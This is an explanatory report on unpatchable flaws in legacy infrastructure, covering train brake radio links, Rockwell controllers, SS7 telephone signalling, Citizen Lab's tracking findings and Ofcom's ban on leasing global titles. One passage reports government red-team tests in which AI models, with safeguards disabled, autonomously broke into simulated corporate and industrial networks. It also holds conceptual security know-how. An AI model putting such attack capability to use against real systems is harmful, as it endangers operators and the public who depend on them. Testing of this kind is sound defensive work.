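# Governing unpatchable legacy infrastructure as AI makes old flaws cheap to exploit

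## Systems built to run for decades

Legacy infrastructure is equipment and software that stays in use after its design has become outdated or its maker has stopped supporting it. Telephone networks, water and power plants, factories and hospitals depend on it. Most of it works well and will keep working for years. Some of it has unpatchable security flaws, which the owner can remove only by replacing the equipment or changing a standard shared with others. Governing these flaws means deciding who must protect, isolate or retire the equipment, by what date and at whose expense. Artificial intelligence (AI) affects those decisions because AI models can now do much of the work of finding and exploiting flaws.

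### Basic terms

A vulnerability, or flaw, is a weakness that lets someone make a system do what its owner did not intend. Suppose a mistake in an electronic door lock's software makes the lock open whenever a visitor types a PIN much longer than the programmer expected. That mistake is the vulnerability. An exploit is a working way to use it, such as a particular long PIN that opens the door every time. A patch is a software change that removes the vulnerability, such as a manufacturer's update that makes the lock reject any PIN of more than six digits. A vulnerability can go unnoticed in a product for decades, and a patch helps only the owners who install it.

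A protocol is an agreed set of rules that machines follow to exchange messages. Companies can email each other because their servers follow the same protocol. Authentication is a check that a message really comes from its apparent sender. For example, a bank may ask a customer to confirm a transfer on a registered phone. Some protocols, mostly older ones, do not include authentication.

Operational technology (OT) consists of computers that monitor or control physical processes, such as those that open and close a water company's valves. The US standards agency NIST also counts building automation, transport systems and door-access systems as OT in its *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023). Information technology (IT), by contrast, handles data such as payrolls and email. Programmable logic controllers (PLCs), small industrial computers that read sensors and drive machinery,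 handle much of the monitoring and control in OT. A PLC at a pumping station might read the water level in a tank and start a pump when it drops below a set mark, day and night, with nobody on site.

### How long the equipment stays in service

The life of software is usually measured by the support period of an operating system, the base software on which a computer's other programs run. Microsoft released Windows 10 in July 2015 with five years of mainstream support and five more of extended support, to end on 14 October 2025. That was in line with the company's earlier systems, according to Redmond Channel Partner's *Windows 10 Will Get Microsoft Support for the Usual 10 Years* (2015). Computers running Windows 10 still work but no longer receive security updates, according to Microsoft's *Windows 10 support has ended on October 14, 2025*. Consumers can enrol in a programme that extends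 the updates to October 2027.

The ten years of support run from the software's release, regardless of when a customer buys it. A factory that bought a Windows 10 control-room computer in 2020 got about five years of ordinary support for a machine it may have planned to keep for fifteen.

NIST says IT components last three to five years, OT components last 10 to 15, and a whole OT system can last more than 20. A course text, *Securing Specialized, OT, and Legacy Systems*, gives 15 to 30 years for OT and says it is normal for a PLC from 1998 to still be running today. These figures are rules of thumb, and the history of a single product gives firmer dates.

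Siemens introduced its S7-300 family of PLCs in about 1994, according to the repair firm Eichler, which says that industry has used the product "millions of times worldwide". In a letter to Polish customers, *Rozpoczęcie fazy wycofywania systemów z rodziny SIMATIC S7-300/ET200M z oferty handlowej* (2023), Siemens announced that it would sell the family as new equipment until 1 October 2025, then only as spare parts or through repair, and would take no orders from October 2033. The family will have been sold new for about 31 years and available to order in some form for about 39. These figures describe the product line, to which Siemens added processors and modules over time, so individual units may be newer. A plant that installed one of the last new units in 2025 and keeps it for NIST's 10 to 15 years will run it until between 2035 and 2040, after Siemens has stopped taking orders for parts.

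A mobile network generation lasts about as long. The second generation (2G), the first to carry calls digitally, went into commercial service in Finland in 1991 and in the United Kingdom soon afterwards. EE and O2 plan to begin switching off their British 2G networks in 2029, and VodafoneThree will follow in 2030, according to *3G and 2G switch-off* (2024, last updated May 2026) by Ofcom, the UK communications regulator. 2G will then have lasted roughly 35 years. The British operators have already closed their newer 3G networks, the first of which opened in 2003.

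Progress is less even elsewhere. *2G and 3G Switch-Off* (2026), by GSA, the trade association for mobile suppliers, counts 139 operators that had completed or planned a 2G shutdown by June 2026. Of these, 56 had finished. Some operators have missed their first target dates, and the count excludes operators with no announced plan.

Hospital scanners have shorter lives, though still longer than an operating system's. COCIR, the European association of medical imaging manufacturers, recommends that no more than 10% of installed scanners be over ten years old. According to COCIR's *Age Profile & Density Medical Imaging Equipment* (2023), about a quarter of Europe's CT scanners and slightly more than a quarter of its MRI scanners had passed that age. COCIR's members sell scanners and gain from a strict rule, but the ages come from four manufacturers' data on installed machines. The share of CT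 scanners over ten years old ranged from 6% in France to 55% in the Baltic countries. Engineering can hardly explain such a wide range among similar machines, so budgets and national policy must account for much of it.

Canada's scanners are somewhat older. Canadian Healthcare Technology's *Canada still lags globally on DI* (2026) reports that more than a third of the country's CT and MRI units were over ten years old in 2022/23, the latest year with data. In its national inventory for the same period, Canada's Drug Agency found average ages between 6.7 and 14.5 years, depending on the type of scanner, and one unit that had reached 30. These averages understate how long scanners stay in service. If hospitals replace machines at a steady rate, ages are spread evenly between zero and the age of retirement, so the average is half the service life. Two of the scanner types in the inventory averaged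 a little over eight years, which would imply retirement at around 16.

### Why owners keep it

Cost is the most obvious reason owners keep old systems. CADTH's *The Canadian Medical Imaging Inventory* estimates that buying a PET-CT scanner, which combines two kinds of imaging in one machine, and building the space for it costs around $10 million. A PLC costs far less, but replacing one still requires recertification, downtime and a capital project, according to *Securing Specialized, OT, and Legacy Systems*. Owners therefore tend to add to what they have. NIST observes that they improve or expand an existing OT system much more often than they design a new one. As a result, a single installation can contain both old and new technology. McNamara (2026), in *New Software. Old Hardware. Emerging Problems*, describes modern software running inside systems that went into service 30 years ago.

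Many of these systems, such as water works and telephone exchanges, also run without a break, so they cannot restart overnight as an office computer can. NIST notes that OT operators must often schedule outages days or weeks ahead, that a simple reboot may be unacceptable, and that high availability requires exhaustive testing before any change goes live. According to the course text, ordinary IT is patched monthly, while OT has a single annual maintenance window. On that annual schedule, a flaw that becomes public just after the window closes stays unpatched for most of a year, even when a patch exists and the owner wants to install it.

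The caution is justified, because a faulty update can stop the process just as an attacker can. *Legacy Systems, Real-World Impacts*, a SecurityWeek article by a security researcher at runZero, explains that a stoppage matters much more in a plant than in a data centre. An IT department can often restore a failed service by adding cheap computing capacity, but "almost nobody has a spare backup factory." The article calls patching many OT devices "difficult to impossible", because the device may sit on an oil field hundreds of miles away, strict regulations may govern unscheduled updates, or the hardware may not accept new programming at all.

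Safety certification adds another delay. Process safety engineers, regulators and outside auditors may all have to approve a change to a safety-related control system, and an organisation's head of information security cannot overrule them. The vendor often has to be involved too. NIST notes that vendors usually make the software changes in OT, because the control programs are specialised and the hardware may be modified, and that a single vendor usually provides all the support. If that vendor drops the product, the owner may find nobody who can make a change that the certifying bodies would accept. Rules meant to prevent accidents can therefore keep a security flaw in place, and a regulator who wants faster patching has to take those rules into account.

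The remaining reason is other people's equipment, which the owner doesn't control. The messaging company LINK Mobility explains in *The global 2G and 3G shutdown is accelerating* that mobile operators in some countries have closed 3G but kept 2G, often because older connected machines still depend on it. An operator that switches off too early cuts off customers who chose their devices expecting the network to last. Visitors from foreign networks also need something their phones can connect to. O2 began withdrawing 2G from visiting phones in October 2025, more than three years before it plans to start the shutdown for its own customers. Plants have a smaller version of the problem because a new controller has to work with the existing control system, and the SecurityWeek article warns that nobody knows whether it will.

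Keeping old equipment is therefore often a sensible decision for reasons of cost and reliability. Security problems arise later because the equipment stays the same while its surroundings change. Until very recently, according to the same article, OT designers gave little thought to passwords because they assumed that everyone on the local network was trustworthy. That assumption was reasonable while plants kept their control networks separate. Owners have since connected more and more of them to office networks, and NIST now warns that physical separation, the traditional safeguard, is not enough. Many older devices also lack the memory and processing power to run security software. For systems whose makers no longer supply patches, NIST recommends compensating controls, which are protections placed around equipment that remains flawed, such as a firewall that inspects incoming traffic.

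### AI and the supply of exploits

By the end of 2026, AI models could break into well-defended test networks without human help. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, builds simulated company networks for them to attack. In April 2026 a model completed an attack on its small, weakly defended network for the first time. By December, two OpenAI models had compromised its hardest network in every completed run, according to the institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). That network had stronger security controls, and its builders had not deliberately planted a way in. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in every attempt, while GPT-6.2 Astra alone succeeded in all 12 of its runs (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). The institute had disabled the models' safeguards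 against misuse, so the results don't show what a member of the public could get the models to do. Earlier in the year, a version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview also became the first model to solve the institute's simulated industrial control system, succeeding in 3 of 10 tries, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. Software makers use the same abilities to repair flaws. Richard Horne, head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), said that AI was enabling people to find and fix flaws faster than ever, and that the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, had patched more than a thousand in one month (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*).

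When a product still receives patches, faster discovery of flaws can favour the defender, provided that owners install the patches before attackers exploit the flaws. Owners of unpatchable equipment don't get this benefit, because researchers and attackers learn more about its weaknesses and no repair follows. Horne attributed the danger to old vulnerabilities "tolerated for far too long" and played down the idea that AI had invented new forms of attack. In *Cyber chief*, a November 2026 announcement, the NCSC blamed the exposure on "tech on the cheap" and said it expected AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years.

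There is less evidence from real attacks than from tests. At the start of November, British officials had seen a surge in the discovery of flaws but no matching rise in their exploitation. Three weeks later, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI and said the technology was lowering attackers' costs, according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). The agency added that none of the weaknesses involved were new. For legacy systems, this could mean that old flaws will become much more dangerous once attackers can search for them easily and in bulk. It could also mean that the easiest old flaws already took so little effort to exploit that AI changes little, and that something else, such as a lack of network access or motive, has been holding attackers back.

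The right policy depends on which of these is true for which equipment. Replacing a telephone signalling system, a plant's controllers or a hospital's scanners takes years and large sums, and carries its own risks. Leaving them in place means relying on protections around flaws that will still be there in ten or twenty years. What should owners, manufacturers and governments do about old flaws that nobody can repair, as flaws become easier to find and exploit?

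## What makes a flaw unpatchable

Whether a flaw is unpatchable depends on who is trying to remove it. The owner of a pumping station usually cannot rewrite the software in its controllers, although the manufacturer can. If the flaw is in a protocol that competitors' products also use, the manufacturer cannot change it either, and the fix has to come from the committee in charge of the standard. A precise definition therefore has to state what prevents the owner from removing the flaw.

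### Five obstacles

Sometimes the flaw is in a shared protocol. Any device that follows the protocol's rules is vulnerable because the rules are weak, and a manufacturer that changed them in its own product would leave that product unable to communicate with the rest. SS7, the signalling protocols that connect older telephone networks, and Modbus, an industrial protocol from 1979, both have this problem. To fix it, their users would have to agree on new rules and then change the equipment at both ends of every link.

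A flaw can also be unpatchable because of the device's hardware. For example, if an electronic door lock opens for an overlong PIN and its program is stored in memory that nobody can rewrite, the flaw will remain until someone replaces the lock. Other devices accept updates but lack the memory or processing power for the one they need, such as an update that adds encryption.

In other cases the hardware could accept a patch, but the maker has stopped support or gone out of business. Owners can rarely write a patch themselves, because they lack the source code (the form of a program that people can read and edit) and many devices reject updates without the maker's digital signature. The obstacle is often commercial. Microsoft, for example, still patches Windows 10 for customers who enrol.

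Certification or uptime requirements can prevent an owner from installing an existing patch until an auditor approves it or the next shutdown arrives. Hospitals often face this delay with medical devices. The delay is usually temporary, but the flaw becomes permanent if approval never comes.

A flaw can also go unpatched because nobody knows the device is there. Suppose a contractor connected a building's boiler controller to the internet in 2012 to read the temperature from home, and left no record. The maker may have published a patch years ago, but no one at the building will install it.

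A flaw is unpatchable in the strict sense if removing it takes new equipment or a new shared standard. Flaws in shared protocols, in fixed hardware and in products whose maker is gone fit this definition. Flaws that remain because of uptime rules, or because the operator has lost track of the device, fit it less well, since a patch would work if it reached the device. People call these flaws unpatchable too, and attackers can use them just as easily. The difference matters a great deal to governments because they can deal with slow approvals and missing records without buying new equipment.

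Equipment is merely unpatched when a patch exists that the owner has not installed but could install at the next ordinary opportunity. It is badly configured when changing a setting, such as a factory password, would remove the weakness. In both cases the owner can fix the weakness alone, with what it already has.

Both kinds of equipment are common. According to Microsoft's *Critical Cybersecurity Challenges*, which uses 2023 figures, 46% of devices in industrial control networks had known flaws that no patch could remove. Another 32% had known flaws that their owners could have patched but had not, and 15% had no known flaws. Owners had patched the remaining 7%, which is fewer than one in five of the devices that a patch could help.

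The 46% figure is not broken down by obstacle and probably leaves out some equipment. Microsoft counted entries in CVE, a public catalogue that numbers each known flaw, but a protocol that never had authentication may have no entry. A survey also cannot include devices that nobody has found.

### The brakes at the rear of US freight trains

US freight trains used to end in a caboose, a car for crew who watched the rear of the train. Railroads replaced it with an end-of-train device, a radio unit that reports to a second unit in the locomotive and applies the rear brakes on command. According to SecurityWeek's *Train Brakes Can Be Hacked Over Radio*, the protocol between the two units has no authentication, so the rear unit cannot verify that a command came from the driver.

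The US cybersecurity agency CISA published the flaw on 10 July 2025 as CVE-2025-1727. According to CISA's *End-of-Train and Head-of-Train Remote Linking Protocol (Update C)*, last revised in September 2025, the flaw affects all versions of the protocol and could let an attacker stop a train suddenly or make its brakes fail. As of that revision, CISA knew of no such attack.

The industry had known about the flaw for much longer, more than a decade according to CISA. Neil Smith, one of two researchers whom CISA credits, says he found it in 2012. Over the next several years he and a predecessor of CISA tried to persuade the Association of American Railroads (AAR), the trade group whose committee maintains the protocol, to fix it. By his account the AAR wanted proof from real trains, which would have been dangerous to provide. Eric Reuter found the flaw independently in 2018 and presented it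 at the hacker conference DEF CON. Smith submitted his findings again in 2024, which led to CISA's notice. He says he has since learned that the AAR first received a report in 2005, 20 years before that notice. Much of this history rests on Smith's word, and in 2016 the AAR called a magazine article based on his findings inaccurate.

Smith also explained the delay in posts reported by Cybersecurity Dive, writing that the AAR's head of information security declined to act because the devices and the protocol were "end of life". Both were still in use on trains. The phrase describes an industry's plans for a product, which can stay in service long after those plans change.

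Smith and CISA disagree about how hard an attack would be. Smith says equipment costing less than $500 could control a train's brakes from a very long distance. Chris Butera, then CISA's acting cybersecurity chief, said an attacker would need access to rail lines, specialised equipment and deep knowledge of the protocol, which made widespread attacks unlikely. But CISA's own notice rates an attack's complexity as low. Both views can be right if stopping one train is fairly easy and stopping hundreds would take people in many places. SecurityWeek notes that attackers disrupted 20 trains in Poland in 2023 by broadcasting stop commands over a different unprotected radio system. AI might supply the knowledge of the protocol, but an attacker would still need somebody within radio range.

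The makers of the devices can do little. Siemens told customers in a security bulletin that it planned no software fix for existing units and could offer no countermeasures of its own, because the flaw is in the AAR's standard. CISA's general advice to use firewalls and keep control systems off the internet does not help much either, because the attack arrives by radio. This is a clear example of a shared-protocol flaw. The makers are known and still in business, and the railroads know where their trains are, but none of them can repair the link alone.

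The AAR chose a replacement protocol in spring 2025. Ondas (2025), which led the protocol's development and hoped to sell the upgrades, estimated that more than 25,000 locomotives and about 45,000 rear units would need them, and expected the work to begin in 2026. Smith expected nothing to be ready before 2027. In a July 2025 statement reported by Luczak in *CISA Issues EoT, HoT Device Advisory*, the AAR said that railroads were working on next-generation devices, but it gave no date and did not mention the flaw.

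There is little public evidence of progress since then. In December 2025, Ondas (2025) announced that the railroads' wireless committee had chosen the new radio standard for their voice network, after its formal adoption on two others. The following August, Ondas (2026) listed drones, balloons and military orders in the highlights of its quarterly results, but no deliveries to railroads. This is only weak evidence that deliveries had not begun, since another supplier may have started first or the sums may have been too small to list, but the results don't support the 2026 start date either.

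### A missing patch and some very old mistakes

CVE-2021-22681, a flaw in programmable logic controllers from the large US manufacturer Rockwell Automation, is harder to classify. The controllers use a secret key to recognise the engineering software allowed to program them, so an attacker who obtains the key can pose as that software. CISA disclosed the flaw in February 2021, and Rockwell has issued no patch. The company advises owners to set a physical switch on the controller to restrict program changes, and to use authenticated communication on the models that support it.

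Rockwell is still in business, knows about the flaw and controls both the controllers and the engineering software, but changing the key would probably be difficult because installed controllers and software both depend on it, and changing one side would cut off the other. This resembles the train problem on the scale of a single company's products. Owners of newer models can switch to authenticated communication without waiting for an industry committee. Owners of older models whose hardware cannot support it must replace the controller or protect it from outside. Because one CVE number can cover both kinds of model, an owner who looks up the flaw also has to check which kind is installed.

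An old flaw can still be patchable, as in EPICS, open-source software that laboratories use to control particle accelerators, telescopes and other large instruments. An AI system took less than four hours to find four flaws in it that were between 14.5 and 31.5 years old. Anyone can edit the source code, and a community of laboratories still maintains it, so people can write and distribute patches. A laboratory might have to delay installing a patch during a long experiment, or might have forgotten about an old computer, but other laboratories can patch in the meantime.

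A cheap AI search found flaws in EPICS that had gone unnoticed for decades, and someone was still there to repair them. Researchers had repeatedly reported the weakness in the train brakes without needing AI to find it, but there was no agreement to replace the vulnerable system.

### What Satya Nadella called unpatchable

On 18 November 2026, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told the DealBook Summit in the United States that "there is a lot of stuff in our critical infrastructure that's unpatchable". *Satya Nadella says much of US critical infrastructure is unpatchable* (Technopolis News, 2026) reports that his examples were firmware, chillers (cooling machines often found in data centres) and heating, ventilation and air-conditioning systems, all of which he said were on the internet. *Керівник Microsoft попередив про вразливості критичної інфраструктури, які неможливо усунути*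 (InternetUA, 2026) reports that he also mentioned transport systems with parts that people can discover online and firmware that nobody can update.

Firmware is the software stored in a device to run its hardware, and much of it can be patched. When it cannot be, the memory may not be rewritable or the maker may have stopped writing updates. Nadella did not name a product in his transport example, so either reason could apply.

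Chillers and ventilation systems could be hard to patch for several reasons at once. They may outlast their makers' support, and a data centre cannot easily turn off its cooling to install an update. Building managers or contractors often buy and run them, so the security staff may have no record of them. None of his examples clearly involves a shared protocol, which is the hardest obstacle for an owner to remove alone.

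Their exposure to the internet is a separate weakness that usually comes from how they are configured. An owner who cannot patch a chiller can often still take its control panel off the public internet, or put it behind a system that checks who is connecting, so part of the danger Nadella described is fairly cheap to fix. He called for large-scale modernisation and for detecting attacks as they happen. Microsoft sells detection software and would gain from that advice, but detection is a reasonable precaution where a flaw can't be patched.

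Nadella also said that AI lets attackers find flaws faster, so companies have less time to test a patch before they install it. Udinmwen (2026), in *Microsoft CEO warns AI tools are forcing companies to deploy emergency patches*, describes the resulting choice between installing at once, which risks a crash, and waiting, which risks an attack. Because certification and uptime matter at a water plant or a hospital, faster patching there is an improvement only if testing gets faster as well.

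### Matching the remedy to the obstacle

The five obstacles require different actions by different people. The last two rows of the table cover equipment that can be patched.

| What stands in the way | Who has to act | What would remove the flaw |
|---|---|---|
| A shared protocol | The standards body and all its users | A new standard, with an agreed date for changing over |
| Hardware that cannot take a fix | The owner | Replacement of the device |
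| A maker that has stopped support or vanished | The maker, or whoever holds its source code | Renewed support, or release of the code and the means to sign updates |
| Certification or uptime | Regulators, auditors and the owner | Quicker approval, or spare equipment that keeps the process running during the update |
| A device nobody knows about | The owner | A search for it, then whatever the device turns out to need |
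| Nothing: merely unpatched | The owner | Installation of the patch |
| Nothing: badly configured | The owner | A changed setting |

A remedy that removes one obstacle may not help with another. A law requiring manufacturers to support their products for longer might help a great deal with chillers, but it would not have fixed the train brakes, because their manufacturers were still there and could not change the protocol. Faster safety approval does not help when a controller's maker never wrote a patch.

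Funding for replacement can also fail to improve security when new equipment must work with old. A railroad that buys a secure rear unit also needs a locomotive that can communicate with it, and as long as old and new equipment run side by side, the new units may have to accept the old, unauthenticated commands as well. Replacing equipment one piece at a time would then add little security until the last old unit was gone. Replacing fixed hardware such as door locks helps immediately, because each new lock secures one more door.

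Owners also have to know which obstacle they face, which requires a record of each device and its maker, software version and protocols. The railroads could give a rough count of their locomotives, but many owners of ventilation systems and boiler controllers would first have to search their buildings to find the devices.

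## SS7 and telephone networks that trust one another

The telephone system has a flaw in a shared protocol, like the one in US train brakes but on a much larger scale. SS7 (Signalling System No. 7), which 2G and 3G networks use, dates from 1975 and gives the receiver no way to verify who sent a message. More than a thousand operators depend on links to one another for calls, texts and roaming, and the UK's NCSC wrote in 2019 that it was "impractical to expect a change in the standard for SS7", according to Ofcom's *Global Titles and Mobile Network Security* (2025). Regulators and operators have therefore concentrated on controlling who can send messages and which ones receiving networks block.

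### What signalling does when a phone roams

Signalling is the control information that telephone networks exchange to connect calls, deliver texts and identify customers. It travels separately from the conversation. Suppose a customer of a British operator lands in Nairobi and turns on her phone. The Kenyan network uses the identity on her SIM card to find her operator, then requests the data it needs to check that the SIM is genuine. The British operator sends that data and a list of the services she pays for, and records which network is now serving her. When her brother in Leeds texts her, her operator uses that record to tell his where to deliver the message.

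Roaming works only if operators answer such questions promptly, including those from companies on the other side of the world. But anyone who can send the same questions from inside the signalling network may be able to find the traveller too. Ofcom warns that an intruder can also divert calls and texts or disrupt a network. Diverted texts are useful to criminals because many banks and websites send login codes by text.

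SS7's designers assumed that only trustworthy operators would use it. Miller and Lange (2026), in *Bad Connection*, a study for the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab, explain that the protocols lack authentication, encryption and any check that a message has arrived unaltered. A message carries its sender's address, but the receiving network cannot confirm that the address is genuine. The main protection was the difficulty of joining the network, which was a reasonable safeguard while the members were few and knew one another.

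### How leasing widened the membership

An operator needs a global title to send SS7 messages between networks. A global title has the same format as a mobile number, but the operator uses it as a network address and never assigns it to a customer's phone. British operators create global titles from the +44 numbers that Ofcom allocates to them. Some have leased theirs to other companies, which could then send messages to mobile networks around the world under the operator's number.

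Most of the stated reasons for leasing global titles were ordinary. In January 2023 Ofcom questioned the holders of +44 mobile numbers, and 37 of the 77 that replied had created global titles. Seven said they let other companies use theirs, and an eighth came forward in August 2024. These eight had 81 leases. The companies leasing from them used 22 for roaming services, 22 for bulk texts such as appointment reminders and login codes, and 18 for authentication services, which look up a phone's details to help detect fraud. Security testers held another four.

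Each lease lets another party send messages over the signalling network without the consent of the operators that receive them. Those operators may not know that the lessee exists, because its traffic appears to come from the lessor, and the lessee can sometimes lease the address to someone else. Foreign networks also tended to presume that traffic from British numbers was safe, which made those numbers more useful to anyone trying to conceal their activity.

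Ofcom commissioned a report on the abuse from Enea, which sells signalling firewalls and can see the traffic that reaches them. Between January 2020 and February 2024, Enea linked thousands of +44 global titles to malicious signalling. It ranked +44 sixth in the world on a score that combines the volume and severity of threats. No other G7 country, and no country in the European Economic Area, was in the top ten. The +44 code also covers Jersey, Guernsey and the Isle of Man, which have their own regulators, so the ranking does not cover British operators alone.

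When Ofcom compared 64 of Enea's examples with its own records, it found that about 40%, the largest share, came from three known lessors. About 30% came from four operators that had told Ofcom they did not lease, so they were either leasing after all or sending the traffic themselves. Another quarter used numbers that Ofcom had withdrawn, for instance after an operator went out of business.

There are few public accounts of what happened to the targets. Ofcom cites an investigation by Lighthouse Reports, a journalism organisation, which linked leased global titles to the extraction of location data from the phone of a journalist in Mexico who was murdered the next day. Ofcom also cites a report by the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, which said a surveillance company had used addresses leased from operators in the Crown Dependencies (Jersey, Guernsey and the Isle of Man) while trying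 to locate Princess Latifa of Dubai as she fled her father. These cases show how serious the harm can be, but Ofcom said the secrecy of the attacks made its full extent hard to quantify.

### Why Diameter did not solve the problem

4G networks use a newer signalling protocol called Diameter, and most 5G networks use it for international roaming. Diameter supports encryption and lets networks authenticate one another. In 2019 the NCSC hoped to see it better secured than SS7. Miller and Lange report that operators largely leave these protections unused and still assume that other networks are honest. They blame the industry for putting efficiency, availability and revenue ahead of security.

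Coordination is probably an obstacle here too, especially as signalling often passes through intermediate carriers. If one operator began to reject unprotected messages, its customers would immediately lose service wherever a roaming partner had not yet started protecting its messages. Most of the benefit would come only after many other operators had followed.

Newer phones also remain exposed to SS7 itself. Where an operator runs old and new networks together, a phone can register on both so that it still works outside 4G coverage. Ofcom notes that SS7 messages can therefore reveal a user's location even when the phone is not using a 2G or 3G service. An attacker with access to both protocols can try one after a firewall has blocked the other.

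### The tracking that Citizen Lab found

Miller and Lange's investigation began in late 2024 with some odd entries in the logs of signalling firewalls. Cellusys, which makes such firewalls, and three other companies in the industry shared data with them. Miller and Lange first looked for the kind of request that surveillance companies are known to send. They grouped requests about the same subscriber that arrived close together under different operators' names, and looked for quirks suggesting that one program had produced them. They then compared the route each message took with the routes its supposed sender had declared to the industry. Finally, they searched older records for the same identifiers.

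This led them to two surveillance campaigns. In the first, on 25 November 2024, somebody spent nearly four hours trying to locate a company executive who was a customer of a Middle Eastern operator, sending requests under the names of several foreign networks. The second came to light in early 2025. Miller and Lange traced its identifiers to more than 15,700 attempts to track phones, going back to October 2022.

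Citizen Lab had already identified one address in the second campaign as a frequent source of tracking requests in a 2023 report. The address was in a range of numbers allocated to Telenabler, a Swedish company that leased global titles. Between October 2023 and April 2025, Miller and Lange counted more than 1,700 further attacks from it, about three a day, and linked over 92% of its traffic to location tracking. Publicly identifying a malicious address evidently does not get it shut down. Too few of the companies that could have stopped the attacks acted during those 18 months, whether the operator that holds the number, the carriers that pass on its messages or the networks that receive them.

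The figures count attempts, many of which may have failed, and cover only networks whose firewall data the researchers could obtain. Some of the requests also have legitimate uses, but repeated and coordinated ones are harder to explain innocently. Miller and Lange do not name a government or company as responsible. They found links between the second campaign and Fink Telecom Services, a Swiss firm, but could not rule out that someone had forged its identifiers. According to *Bad Connection* (2026), Citizen Lab's accompanying Q&A, such campaigns typically target prominent people, and the researchers had found no case of an ordinary user being tracked.

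The study names three networks as repeated points of entry for 4G tracking requests: 019Mobile in Israel, Tango Networks in the UK, and Airtel Jersey, which the Channel Islands operator Sure bought in late 2024. Miller and Lange stress that finding an operator's address in an attack does not prove that the operator took part, because an outsider may have leased or forged the address.

019Mobile denied that the traffic was its own. Nagar (2026), its head of IT and security, replied in *Questions regarding Citizen Lab Report* that neither the company nor the larger operator that carries its traffic recognised the network names in question. The larger operator added that its equipment would have rejected such messages. Nagar offered to examine the underlying records. Miller and Lange said the reply did not change their conclusions. If somebody forged 019Mobile's identity, its denial could be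 true and the attacks could still have happened much as the study describes.

Sure did not deny leasing access. In a letter, *Enquiry regarding Diameter protocol signalling* (2026), its chief executive wrote that the company provides signalling to "a small number of specialist providers" for services such as fraud detection and login codes, but does not lease access "directly or knowingly" for tracking people. He said Sure was investigating and had told its local regulators. He also objected to the deadline, since Citizen Lab had sent its questions on 17 April and wanted answers by the 22nd. Even if Sure's statement is accurate, it covers only what the company knows, and a lessor may not know what its customers' customers are doing. Tango Networks UK had not answered Citizen Lab when the study came out, and did not respond to a request for comment from CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site.

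### What a signalling firewall can stop

The usual compensating control is a signalling firewall, which inspects messages arriving from other networks and drops the kinds that an outside network has no good reason to send. Operators supplement it with tools that watch for suspicious patterns and with tests in which hired specialists try to get past it. In the second campaign that Miller and Lange describe, a firewall blocked a malicious message before it reached the target's phone.

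A firewall cannot block every attack because, as Ofcom explains, some use the same kinds of message as legitimate services. For example, a bank may hire a fraud-checking company to find out whether a customer's phone is in the country where someone is using her card. That company may send her operator a request for her location, and a company hired to stalk her could send an identical one. If the firewall blocks both requests, the fraud check stops working, but if it lets both through, the stalker learns where she is. Attackers can also spread their requests over many global titles on different networks, so that each sender appears to make only a few.

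Protection is uneven too. Miller and Lange cite industry surveys that found slow deployment of protections and little defence against attacks that combine old and new networks. Under the UK government's security code, large and medium-sized operators should treat incoming signalling as untrusted, but the code phases in the necessary measures from March 2024 to March 2028. Firewalls that filter incoming signalling mainly protect an operator's own customers. They don't protect people abroad when somebody leases one of the operator's addresses and uses it to attack them.

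### Ofcom's ban on leasing

The mobile industry first tried to deal with leasing through a voluntary code. In March 2023 the GSMA, the trade association for mobile operators, strongly recommended that its members stop leasing global titles. It asked those who continued to vet their customers, route the customers' messages through their own networks, block any that the declared service did not need, and end a lease if the customer had lied about its purpose. Ofcom found that no lessor had signed the code by early 2025. Seven GSMA members had declared their support, but they said they did not lease except where the code allowed it. Of the seven lessors that Ofcom questioned about the code, four had not implemented it, two had adopted parts and one was still working on it.

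Several operators suggested making the code compulsory. Ofcom replied that even careful lessors had failed to prevent abuse. The four largest lessors, which accounted for 91% of leases to outside companies, all appeared in Enea's data as sources of malicious signalling, and one of them had the most thorough checks of any lessor. This evidence is suggestive but not conclusive, because a lessor with 20 customers is more likely to have a bad one than a lessor with two, and Ofcom did not publish how much malicious traffic came from each lessor. But Ofcom also argued that a single misuse could cause severe and irreparable harm, in which case even a low failure rate would be too high.

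Ofcom also preferred a ban because it would be easier to enforce. Under a compulsory code, Ofcom would have had to show that somebody had misused an address, often against a person on a foreign network, and that the lessor had failed to take reasonable precautions. Under a ban, it needs to show only that the lease exists. Ofcom did not expect competition to solve the problem either, because the lessor collects the rent while the harm usually falls on other networks' customers.

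On 22 April 2025, Ofcom banned new leases of global titles with immediate effect and gave existing leases a year to end, instead of the nine months it had first proposed. Providers of connections built into vehicles had until 22 October 2026, as did virtual operators (which sell mobile service over another company's network) that were moving to a host's equipment. Operators may still share global titles within a corporate group and with suppliers that use them only to serve the operator. Ofcom also barred companies from creating global titles from numbers that another operator had passed on to them, which would have been an easy way around the ban.

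Ofcom's comparison of costs and benefits was largely qualitative. It could not quantify the harm, and only one lessor had given it information on the cost of moving customers to other arrangements. It judged the costs limited because alternatives existed for every British use it had identified, some lessors were already moving their customers, and none had called the expense excessive. The eventual closure of 2G and 3G would force most of these changes anyway, so some of the cost would have come later regardless.

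The vehicle exemption shows why the last part of a migration can take so long. One company had built a leased address into the SIMs of its connected cars and began updating them over the air in 2018. The updates reached about 89% of the fleet that year and about 94% by 2024, but those made in 2024 covered only 0.03% of the fleet. At that rate, most of the remaining cars will presumably leave the road before they are updated. The company asked for an extension to the end of 2027. Ofcom refused, partly because the company could use a substitute called global title modification in the meantime. Ofcom has warned that this substitute could itself be misused to produce malicious signalling.

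Opponents of the ban disagreed about what would work better. Jersey Airtel wanted lighter requirements for small operators, but Ofcom thought attackers would seek out the operators with the weakest rules. Vodafone and Virgin Media O2 suggested allowing a single level of leasing, with Ofcom's approval and a public register. Ofcom replied that its evidence of misuse concerned direct lessees, so banning only subleasing would miss the problem. The operator Sure questioned the evidence, arguing that some of the traffic might come from badly configured equipment. Ofcom accepted that this was true of Enea's broadest count but pointed to narrower measures that also ranked British numbers high.

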